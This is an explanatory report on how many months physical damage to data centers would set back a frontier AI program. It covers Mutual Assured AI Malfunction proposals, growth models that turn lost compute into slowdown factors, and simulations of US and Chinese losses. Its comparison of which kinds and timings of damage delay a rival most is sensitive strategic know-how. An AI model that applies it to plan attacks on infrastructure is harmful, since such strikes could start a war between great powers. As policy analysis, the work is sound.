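# Estimating how many months physical damage would set back a frontier AI program

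## What it means to set an AI program back by some number of months

A frontier AI program is a company's or state's effort to build the most capable AI models of its time. The work runs on specialized chips in large data centers, and fires, disasters or attacks can destroy both the chips and the buildings. Since 2025, analysts of the rivalry between the United States and China have argued openly about whether one country would, or should, damage the other's AI infrastructure to keep it from pulling ahead. Much of the argument depends on how many months the damage would set the program back, because few leaders would risk a war to delay a rival by two weeks, but more might do so to delay it by five years.

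### The proposals that use the number

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the proposal that most of the later debate responds to. They argue that a state has two reasons for alarm when a rival gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might control the system and dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems to be heading there, and because each state can foresee this, none should dare to try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side gains by striking first. The sabotage could range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centers, though they think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary". They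 describe the effect of the standoff as a delay, saying it "postpones the emergence of superintelligence".

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, attaches a length to the postponement. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the MAIM argument into three claims and gives each a probability, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

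- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will act against the American program, and the attacks will delay US AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. This is Delaney's estimate of the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. The dynamic includes cyberattacks, threats and a negotiated slowdown as well as strikes, so 25% is not the chance that a strike on data centers would work. The six-month threshold comes from the second claim. Delaney's reasons for and against it concern China's willingness to act (its distrust of American intentions, its fear of escalation, the lack of clear red lines),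 so they provide no way to estimate how much delay a given amount of damage would cause.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney had also doubted that the damage would last. They pointed out that a state can rebuild destroyed data centers and move training to other sites, so an attacker cannot count on success the way a nuclear power can count on its missiles.

The idea moved closer to government planning in August 2026. Jacob Stokes, a former White House national security official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) about a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that performs a wide variety of tasks at a human level, is imminent or already exists. He recommends that policymakers run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep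 China from building AGI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the preparations Stokes wants extend to strikes on Chinese data centers. According to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, Stokes told an online audience in early September that US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary, and conceded that such measures could lead to all-out war between the two countries. In the same report, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that attacking data centers because of what they might one day do would be extremely reckless.

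Defenders also need an estimate of the delay. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter conflict over AI by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. In effect, that means making the delay from any attack too short for the attack to be worthwhile.

### Compute, and what a lab does with it

Compute can mean either the computing capacity of AI chips at a given moment or the total number of operations they perform, for example over a training run lasting weeks or months. Damage to a data center reduces its capacity, so a training run takes longer to perform the operations it needs.

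An AI developer uses compute in four main ways. Training runs produce new models by adjusting their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that anyone with access can copy. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test whether a new idea is worth using in a large training run. Research agents are copies of existing models that write code, launch experiments and read the results. Serving customers means running finished models to answer their requests. Research compute is the compute used for the first three.

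The split matters because a developer can choose which use absorbs a loss. Take an invented developer with 100 units of compute, 60 for research and 40 for customers, and suppose it loses 30. If research takes the whole loss, research compute falls by half. If customers take it, research carries on at 60 and the business suffers. The same physical damage could therefore slow research a lot or hardly at all. (Hendrycks and colleagues draw a similar line when they ask states to spare data centers that "merely run consumer-facing AI services".)

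AI models improve through algorithmic progress as well as through more chips. Algorithmic progress means better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models needed, and that its developers partly credited better algorithms. The commentary concludes that counting chips and data centers may be an unreliable way to judge how far a rival has come.

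Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a lab that triples its chips and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute. Physical damage immediately reduces only the compute, because the algorithms survive in people's memories and in files stored elsewhere.

Suppose a lab loses half its chips, replaces none, and over the next year finds methods twice as efficient. Its effective compute is back to its level before the damage. But the lab is still behind, because with all its chips and the same methods it would have had twice as much, or more if it had also bought chips. "Recovered" can therefore mean a return to the old level or to the path the lab was on, which takes longer.

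### Delay, slowdown, lead and gap on one graph

A setback can be shown on a graph of capability against time, as two rising curves with one to the left of the other. Any measure of capability works as long as better models score higher on it. One candidate is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time.

In the first reading, both curves describe the same program. The left curve is the baseline, the path the program would have followed without the damage, and the right curve is the path it follows after the damage. The two are identical until the day of the damage. A given height on the curves is a milestone, a defined level of capability such as a time horizon of one working month. The horizontal distance between the curves at that height is the absolute delay, the number of months by which the program reaches the milestone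 later than on its baseline.

The slowdown factor describes the same damage as a ratio, namely how many times longer a given stretch of progress takes after a loss of compute. If the program needed 8 more months to reach the milestone and now needs 12, the slowdown factor is 1.5 and the absolute delay is 4 months. In general:

absolute delay = (slowdown factor − 1) × months the baseline needed from the date of damage

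So a slowdown factor gives no number of months until somebody adds how far off the milestone was.

The two curves can also represent two countries. The horizontal distance between them at a given height is the lead, the number of months between one country reaching a milestone and the other reaching it. The vertical distance on a given date is the capability gap, the difference in ability between the two countries' best models. Wildeford and Delaney are describing the lead when they put China "only about six months behind" the United States from 2022 to 2025.

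The capability gap implied by a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If time horizons double every six months, the leader's best model handles tasks twice as long as the follower's. If they double every two months, it handles tasks eight times as long. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay defending *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if AI begins to speed up AI research, a small gap in time could become a large gap in ability. Delaney agrees that the capability gap is what matters for a state's security, although the debate measures leads in months.

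A delay to the leading program also doesn't always change its lead. If the leader loses six months and a rival six months behind loses nothing, the lead disappears. But if the attacked country retaliates and both programs lose six months, the lead stays the same. Hu Xijin, former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, responded to Stokes by calling for retaliation against American military bases and data centers, according to 蕃新聞.

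A lead can also shrink without anyone being delayed. A country that steals the leader's weights shrinks the lead immediately, which is why the reply under the essay describes weight theft as arguably a kind of MAIM attack. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also helps a follower catch up without damaging the leader's hardware.

### Why "six months" needs a baseline, a milestone and a date

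A complete claim about delay would be, for example, that if the program lost half its research compute on January 1, 2028, and got none of it back for six months, its first model with a time horizon of one working month would arrive six months later than it otherwise would have. Delaney's threshold specifies only the six-month delay, not the damage, its date, the recovery time or the milestone. That is reasonable for a rough probability, but two people could accept the 25% and have quite different events in mind.

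The same damage can cause a longer or shorter setback depending on which milestone is used to measure it. The table shows a hypothetical program whose pace of progress halves on the day of the damage. In one case the pace never recovers, and in the other it returns to normal after six months, without making up the lost progress.

| Months to the milestone on the baseline | Delay if the pace halves for good | Delay if the pace halves for six months |
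|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 24 | 24 months | 3 months |

One of the table's six cells shows a six-month delay. If the damage is lasting, the delay grows with the distance to the milestone, so the same attack delays superintelligence by more than it delays next year's model. If the damage is temporary, the delay levels off as that distance grows. Real programs may not follow either pattern so simply.

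A usable milestone must also be something an observer could recognize, and AGI may not be. CNAS divides the race into phases according to which side has AGI, and warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". In the same report, CNAS calls for tracking performance thresholds for frontier systems. These would make better milestones, because the date a system reaches a threshold on a test can be recorded.

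The baseline is harder to establish because nobody observes it. Suppose the program in the bottom right cell reaches its milestone 27 months after the damage. An analyst who assumes that progress would have continued at a steady pace calculates that, without the damage, the program would have reached the milestone at month 24, and records a delay of three months. A colleague thinks that AI research agents would have doubled the pace after the first year. The second twelve months of work would then have taken six, so the program would have reached the milestone at month 18, which makes the delay nine months. They agree on the arrival date, but Delaney's threshold falls between their estimates of the delay.

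The threat of attack can slow an AI program before any damage occurs, so the measured setback depends on the baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building data centers deep underground can take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, so a program that took this precaution would slow itself down even if no attack came. Delaney's 25% includes slowdowns from threats and bargaining, so its natural baseline is an unthreatened program. For a single strike, the natural baseline is the program as it stood the day before, with its precautions already in place. An analyst who measures a delay against an unthreatened program and attributes it all to the strike will overstate the strike's effect.

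The delay also depends on when the damage happens, partly because the stock of chips is growing so fast. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If a program's compute doubles every year, a loss equal to half of today's stock would be a quarter of next year's. A developer that has finished training a model and stored the weights elsewhere keeps the model if the building is destroyed, while one about to start training loses the compute it needs to begin. A lasting slowdown also causes a longer delay when more work remains before the milestone. If the pace halves permanently 24 months before the milestone was due, the delay is 24 months, but if it halves four months before, the delay is four months.

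## Growth models that turn less compute into slower progress

Economists often treat technology as the output of research, where more research brings faster improvement but each new idea is harder to find than the last. Analysts have borrowed this approach to calculate how much a loss of compute would slow AI progress, expressed as a slowdown factor. Any such model needs a link from compute and algorithms to the ability of the finished AI system, and another from compute to better algorithms. Analysts disagree most about the second link, which determines how far a lab short of chips can keep improving through better methods alone.

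### Time horizons that grow in step with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to time horizons if AI companies could no longer expand their compute as fast. They started from two trends. METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do, had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for training and experiments, which they estimated from tax filings and data from the research group Epoch AI, had also grown at a roughly constant rate.

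Their model has two equations. Let H be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, X the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. (The paper uses other letters for some of these.) The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

H = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function. The second equation describes algorithmic progress, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

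growth rate of A ∝ X^e ÷ A^b

The exponent e measures how much research speeds up when a lab adds compute. If e is 0.5, a lab needs four times the experiment compute to find improvements twice as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, a lab whose algorithms are twice as good improves them at half the rate.

For A to grow at a steady rate, X^e and A^b must grow equally fast, so A grows e/b times as fast as X. After a lab changes its compute, the growth rate of A takes time to settle at this level. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the half-life of this adjustment is only months while compute is growing so quickly, and they ignore the adjustment.

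The last step combines the equations. Let s be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total, then:

growth rate of H = s × (1 + e/b) × growth rate of compute

Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, s must have been constant too. So the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon's doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen.

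The equations leave out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, using an estimate that labor has about two thirds of the weight in OpenAI's algorithmic research, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen, and the 2033 forecast

If s is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line, provided all the models use the same algorithms. Few sets of models meet that condition. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the remaining time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

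They then fitted parallel lines to all 30 data points, one line for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within those groups (R² = 0.906). The points flattened out at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the largest ones with too little data for their size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have trained it equally well, and the R² rose to 0.949.

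This is decent evidence for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it comes from only two model families and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It is no evidence for the second equation, because comparing models that share their algorithms cannot show whether better algorithms depend on more compute.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth stays close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. In the forecast, this slowdown delays the point at which a model completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For the same tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period, as with the lasting slowdown in the previous section's table. If each extra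 unit of compute also yields less progress than the one before, the delays get longer, and a one-week time horizon slips by seven years instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues modeled compute that keeps growing, only more slowly, but their equations can also describe physical damage, which removes a large amount at once. Suppose a lab loses half its compute in a day and then expands at its old rate. Its compute stays one doubling time behind where it would have been, and its algorithms eventually fall behind by the same interval. In the OpenAI data, compute and time horizons both doubled roughly every seven months, so the program ends up about seven months late. Losing 90% of its compute would set the lab back 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months. In both cases the delay is shorter at first, because the lab keeps the algorithms it has already found.

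That calculation depends on the lab's compute resuming its old growth rate the day after the damage. If compute never grows again, progress in this model keeps slowing. With b equal to 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.

### Faster growth since 2025

The forecast quickly became outdated. In early 2026, after updating its set of tasks, METR estimated in *METR Time Horizons* that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2026) lowered an estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and a colleague chose 4.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant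 to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Whitfill and colleagues published their forecast in November 2025. If the doubling time had been four months from then on instead of seven, AI would reach a month-long time horizon in about two years, around the end of 2027, rather than the three to four years implied by the old trend.

The 2029 baseline was therefore probably too late. OpenAI's compute growth was expected to slow only after about 2028, so the slowdown would do little to delay a month-long time horizon reached around the end of 2027, but it would delay later milestones.

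### Why a sudden loss needs different bookkeeping

A 2026 analysis estimates how much longer a lab would need to get from one level of capability to another if its research compute suddenly fell to a tenth when it reached the first level. The median estimate is about six times longer, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The analysis uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that the AI Futures Project described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

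The modification changes how the model counts compute. The original AI Futures Model, like several others, measures a lab's progress as the total training compute the lab has ever used, multiplied by the efficiency of its current algorithms. This works while compute grows smoothly, but it goes wrong in two ways after a sudden loss of compute.

A hypothetical lab has used 100 units of training compute so far and was adding 100 more each year. Damage cuts the yearly addition to 10. For simplicity, this example assumes the lab also finds algorithms twice as efficient on the day of the damage.

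| How the analyst counts compute | Effective compute just before the damage | One year after |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the past total to a tenth as well | 100 | 40 |
| Keep the past total, and multiply all of it by the new efficiency | 100 | 220 |
| Keep the past total, and apply the new efficiency only to new compute | 100 | 120 |

The first method cuts the past total, as if the lab had lost its best model. This overstates the slowdown if the lab stored the weights elsewhere, because it can still train that model further and use it for research. The second method keeps the whole total and multiplies it by the new efficiency. This understates the slowdown, because a better training technique doesn't improve training that has already finished. The lab has to train with the new technique to benefit from it, and it now has only a tenth as much compute.

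The analysis uses the third method, which probably still underestimates the slowdown somewhat. It treats all training as one continuous run, but labs sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the compute.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

Call M the effective compute in a lab's best model. If T is the training compute the lab can run in a year, it adds T × A to M each year, so the growth rate of M is

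g = T × A ÷ M

If the lab's research compute falls by a factor of K, with the cut spread evenly over training, experiments and AI research agents, T and g both become K times smaller. Some of the lost speed then comes back because the lab keeps finding better algorithms. As long as A grows faster than M, the ratio of A to M rises, and g rises with it. The recovery stops when M and A grow at the same rate.

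Let N be the remaining slowdown factor. We can compare the damaged lab with an otherwise identical undamaged lab when each reaches the same M, which the undamaged lab does earlier. Their AI research agents are then equally capable, so their research differs because of compute and the algorithms they already have.

1. The damaged lab has T ÷ K and grows at g ÷ N. For the first formula to hold at the same M, its algorithms must be K ÷ N times as efficient as its twin's. It has had to make up for missing chips with better methods.
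2. With K times less compute, its research effort is K^e times smaller.
3. Its algorithms are already better, so further improvements are harder to find. That slows it by another factor of (K ÷ N)^b.
4. M grows at the same rate as A, so the total slowdown is the product of the last two effects: N = K^e × (K ÷ N)^b.

Multiplying both sides by N^b gives N^(1+b) = K^(e+b), and therefore

N = K^((e+b)/(1+b))

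The formula's limits are sensible and match those in the analysis. When ideas get harder to find extremely fast, b is very large and N approaches K, so a tenfold cut in compute slows the lab nearly tenfold. When ideas barely get harder to find, b is close to zero and N is about K^e, which reflects only the loss of research effort.

With the illustrative values e = 0.5 and b = 1, the exponent is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A tenfold cut then gives a factor of 10^0.75, about 5.6, and a halving gives 2^0.75, about 1.7. In the tenfold case, lost research effort accounts for a factor of 3.2. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from having to search further along, because by then the damaged lab needs algorithms 1.8 times as efficient as its twin's.

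How much the physical damage raises K depends on how the developer divides the lost compute between research and customers. The hypothetical developer in the previous section had 60 units of compute for research and 40 for customers, and lost 30. If the whole loss comes out of research, K is 2 and N is about 1.7. If both uses shrink in proportion, K is 1.43 and N is 1.3. If the whole loss comes out of customer compute, K is 1 and research does not slow.

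Turning N into months needs another precaution. The comparison freezes compute and staff in both labs from the day of the damage, so the baseline is a lab that has stopped growing. Take a milestone that such a lab would reach in 12 months. Halving its compute adds about 8 months. Cutting it to a tenth adds five years at the median, and between two and a half and seven years across the 80% interval. Real labs keep buying chips. An undamaged lab that did so would pull further ahead than N implies, and a damaged lab that rebuilt would lose less. (A 2026 simulation of strikes on AI infrastructure uses the same account of software progress with other assumptions about future compute.)

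### Whether software can improve without more chips

Both models use the same law for algorithmic progress but differ in what they count as research input. In the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, experiment compute is the only input, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. They say this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, and that their forecasts hold only until one begins, if it ever does.

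In the AI Futures Model, research effort is the product of how many experiments a lab can run and its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. More capable AI systems have better taste and so find better algorithms, which make the next systems more capable. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, this loop speeds up even without new chips. Under one developer's parameter settings, the chance of this was 38%.

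The AI Futures Model limits how much coding labor can raise research effort. Even unlimited coding labor multiplies it by about 15 at most, though the 90% interval for that ceiling runs from 2 to 201. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) explains how a ceiling arises from a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. A parameter called ρ sets how well one input can replace the other, and when ρ is negative, unlimited labor with fixed compute produces only a limited amount. If labor and compute have equal weight, output can rise at most 32-fold when ρ is −0.2 and fourfold when ρ is −0.5. The feedback loop in the AI Futures Model depends on research taste because the ceiling on coding labor doesn't apply to it.

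This disagreement matters most when AI already does much of the research. Before then, a lab in the AI Futures Model also depends heavily on compute. With the parameter values of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, full automation of coding happens in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, that date moves to 2039, so progress that would have taken three years takes twelve. If growth stops at the start of 2029, coding automation arrives only about a year late, but getting from there to superintelligence takes four years instead of 1.3.

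The evidence for this assumption is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which supports Whitfill and colleagues' version. Critics reply that researchers first developed the three biggest advances, including the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), in runs roughly ten million times smaller than current frontier training runs. If small experiments can reliably find improvements that work at full scale, a lab with few chips can keep finding them.

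According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

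This does not necessarily contradict the proportional model, in which progress should double its pace only if compute does, because Whitfill and colleagues' result concerns training and experiment compute together. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, centers an objection to METR on the missing experiment compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments too. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this brings the share of the acceleration due to AI itself below 50%.

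Tadepalli's account is plausible, but the extra compute is inferred from Anthropic's incentives, not measured. METR's estimate of the acceleration is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If Tadepalli is right, damage to a lab's chips would also undo much of its recent acceleration. If METR is closer, the lab would keep more of it, though AI assistants also need chips.

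### Which parameters matter most

The slowdown factor in the formula depends on e and b. The table gives it for a tenfold cut in compute over an illustrative range of both.

| | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| e = 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| e = 0.7 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

These values cover almost the same range as the analysis's 80% interval. For a halving of compute, the same nine combinations give values between 1.4 and 1.9. An analyst who is unsure about e and b can therefore still make a useful estimate for moderate damage, but for severe damage the estimates vary by more than a factor of two.

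Most of the uncertainty in the 2026 analysis comes from the current rate of software progress, which affects the estimate of b. Analysts can't directly observe how fast ideas are getting harder to find, so they infer it by comparing growth in research effort with growth in algorithmic efficiency. If both double every year, b is 1. If effort doubles while efficiency quadruples, b is 0.5, and with e at 0.5 a tenfold cut in compute slows the lab by a factor of 4.6 instead of 5.6. Faster software progress therefore means a smaller setback, and estimates of that progress differ widely.

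The AI Futures Project estimated the other important parameter, e, by polling AI researchers. Its estimate of 0.4 implies that ten times the experiment compute would make research about 2.5 times as effective. Tadepalli uses 0.45, from an earlier model. Both values are informed guesses by people who have never run a frontier lab on a tenth of its compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes only some of the model's parameter values as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses.

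The value of e also depends on how much of the research AI does. Fewer chips mean fewer experiments whoever does the research, but they also mean fewer researchers when the researchers are AI agents. By one rough estimate, cutting compute fivefold would slow algorithmic progress about twofold with human researchers (e ≈ 0.43) and about 3.5-fold with AI researchers (e ≈ 0.78). The simulations behind the sixfold figure also show a smaller slowdown when AI does less of the research, with the median dropping to about fivefold if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding.

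## Simulations of a sudden loss of computing capacity

The slowdown factor does not account for the chips that labs keep adding. To calculate a delay in months, an analyst has to estimate how much compute the program has in each month after the loss and how much it would have had otherwise. A 2026 simulation does this for the United States and China. Its author concludes that even enormous losses of compute would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years but not prevent it.

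### A compute forecast, national shares and a model of software

The simulation starts from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects growth in the world's AI chips based on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. The forecast counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure processing performance relative to Nvidia's H100 chip.

The author then splits the world total between countries, giving China about 14%. That share falls to 9% by the date of the loss because the author expects tighter controls on imports, smuggling and rented access. The 14% draws on two estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had procured by any route, and a companion article by Nick Corvino worked backward from the compute that Chinese models need for training and serving customers.

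These shares are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Legal purchases and domestic production account for roughly another 1.2 million, so the total could be between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The uncertainty matters less because the simulation compares each country with its own baseline and measures damage as a percentage. A wrong share mostly changes how far the country is from superintelligence when the loss occurs.

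The third input is the AI Futures Project's model of software progress. With these inputs, the simulation runs in four steps:

1. It defines milestones as amounts of effective compute. One is the amount needed to train an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and another is the amount needed for superintelligence.
2. It projects each country's compute month by month to get a baseline.
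3. It removes a share of that compute from some date on, which gives an altered path.
4. It runs the software model on both paths and records how much later the altered path reaches each milestone.

The simulations vary the share of installed compute lost, whether the supply of new chips also falls, whether the losses continue, and whether the government gives the surviving compute to one developer.

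### Why a one-time loss washes out

A one-time loss of 50% to 90% of a country's installed compute has very little effect on the simulated timeline if new chips keep arriving as planned, because most of the compute a growing program will ever use has not been built yet.

Suppose a country's capacity doubles every nine months, so that it has twice its present stock after nine months and four times after eighteen. Now half the stock disappears, and every planned addition still arrives on schedule. The country is short by the same number of chips from then on, but that number becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total. To have twice the original stock, it must wait until the undamaged stock would have been 2.5 times the original, which happens at month 11.9. In general:

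months late = 9 × log₂(1 + share lost ÷ size of the stock relative to the original)

| Stock, relative to the day of the loss | Due without the loss | Months late after losing half | Months late after losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Month 0 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| 2× | Month 9 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 4× | Month 18 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 8× | Month 27 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

So the stock of chips reaches twice its original size about three months late, and four times its original size about six weeks late. The total number of operations performed since the loss recovers more slowly than the stock, because the program never regains the operations it missed while it had fewer chips. After losing half its chips, the country would need until about month 20 to perform the operations it would otherwise have finished by month 18.

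The previous section's calculation gave a much longer delay for the same damage because it assumed the surviving stock would grow at its old percentage rate. Here the additions stay the same size as before the damage. This is the better assumption if the chip factories are working and customers still have money, since a factory's output doesn't depend on how many of its earlier chips have survived. New output can also be very large compared with old stocks. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a family of AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as its median estimate of China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

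Growing compute also helps a lab that has lost time rather than chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a lab whose compute doubles every six months and whose research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A lab starting a year late could follow the same path at the same pace using an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it used half, it would make up some of the lost time. In the model, stopping all research for the first 12 months while chips keep arriving delays the last milestone by only about five months.

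### When the supply of new chips falls too

The effect of a one-time loss of installed compute fades because the program keeps adding chips, so the results change when the simulation cuts future supply. If more than 90% of new chips fail to arrive for years, the longest delay is nearly ten times what a one-time loss produces. This longest delay occurs when the loss happens early. A late cut in supply causes little delay, because by then the program already has most of the chips it needs.

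Cutting both installed compute and future supply doesn't raise the peak delay much, but the delay shrinks more slowly as the milestone approaches. A program that has lost its installed chips depends on new ones again, so losing that supply matters even close to the milestone.

A calculation based on chips alone reproduces this pattern. It uses the same nine-month doubling time, and its milestone is the number of operations the undamaged program would have performed by a given date. The table shows the delay in months.

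| What the program loses | Milestone 6 months away | 18 months away | 36 months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed compute, once | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% of all later additions | 1 | 12 | 25 |
| Both | 19 | 27 | 29 |

The bottom row describes a program permanently reduced to a tenth of its baseline compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* provides a rough check, since it treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth about one to two years. The table's 19 to 29 months is somewhat longer, which makes sense because a damaged leader has nobody ahead to copy, unlike a country trailing a rival with ten times its compute.

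The calculation leaves out software progress. A program short of chips finds better algorithms more slowly, but each one it finds reduces the number of operations it still needs.

In the simulation's most severe case, the country loses 90% of its installed compute and then 90% of the new compute it installs each month, while supply is also reduced. If supply has fallen by 90%, only about 1% of the planned additions survive. The delay grows sharply in this case because research has diminishing returns to compute. A lab cuts its least valuable work first, so each further loss of chips stops more valuable work.

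Even so, progress continues in every case, because the lab keeps its algorithms and can still run experiments on the hardware it has left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion without a simulation. Some advances in AI do not depend on large clusters in particular places, so sabotage could delay the most advanced systems but would probably not stop progress for good.

### Why the date of the loss matters so much

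The simulation's author commented that the delay shrinks from about 7.5 years to about six months as the date of the loss of computing capacity moves later.

The first is the share of its compute that a program has yet to install. With a nine-month doubling time, a program 36 months from a milestone has installed a sixteenth of the chips it will have when it gets there, while a program six months away has installed almost two thirds. If a program keeps its existing chips but loses most of its new ones, the delay is 25 months in the first case and little more than one month in the second (middle row of the table).

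The second is acceleration. In the AI Futures Project's account, AI systems do more and more of the research, so the last stretch before superintelligence goes fastest. Gan (2026) quantifies this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using the same 18-month scenario, in which the program covers the second half of the distance in about three months. A lasting slowdown multiplies the remaining time, so the same loss of computing capacity causes about a sixth as much delay at the halfway point as at the start.

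When the program recovers quickly, however, an early loss causes less delay than a late one. In the top row of the table, a one-time loss delays a nearby milestone by five months and a distant one by two, because new chips have more time to make up for the loss before the distant milestone. Gan's equations give the same result. A 12-month halt at the start of the 18-month period delays its end by about five months, but one that begins at month 15 delays it by almost eleven. An early loss is therefore worse only if it also reduces the compute that arrives later.

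### Giving the surviving compute to one developer

A government whose leading AI program has just lost most of its chips could take over other companies' surviving chips instead of waiting for new ones. In the simulation, the leading developer receives 90% of the country's surviving compute in the month of the loss and 90% of the compute built afterward, and uses all of it for research. Before the loss, that developer used about 37% of its compute to serve customers.

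An invented country has 100 units of compute, and its leading developer owns 25. Customers use 37% of the developer's compute, which leaves about 16 units for research. If the country loses half its compute and the government gives the developer 45 of the 50 surviving units for research, the developer's research compute nearly triples. With the same 90% share of surviving compute, the developer would have more research compute than before unless the country lost more than about 82% of its compute.

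After a 90% loss, 10 units survive and the developer gets nine of them. Its research compute falls by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 10, which lowers the slowdown factor from 5.6 to about 1.5 under the illustrative parameters from the previous section.

Similarly, in the simulation, centralization almost cancels the delay from a combined loss of installed compute and future supply. When only future supply falls, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime, in which case the damage speeds up its progress.

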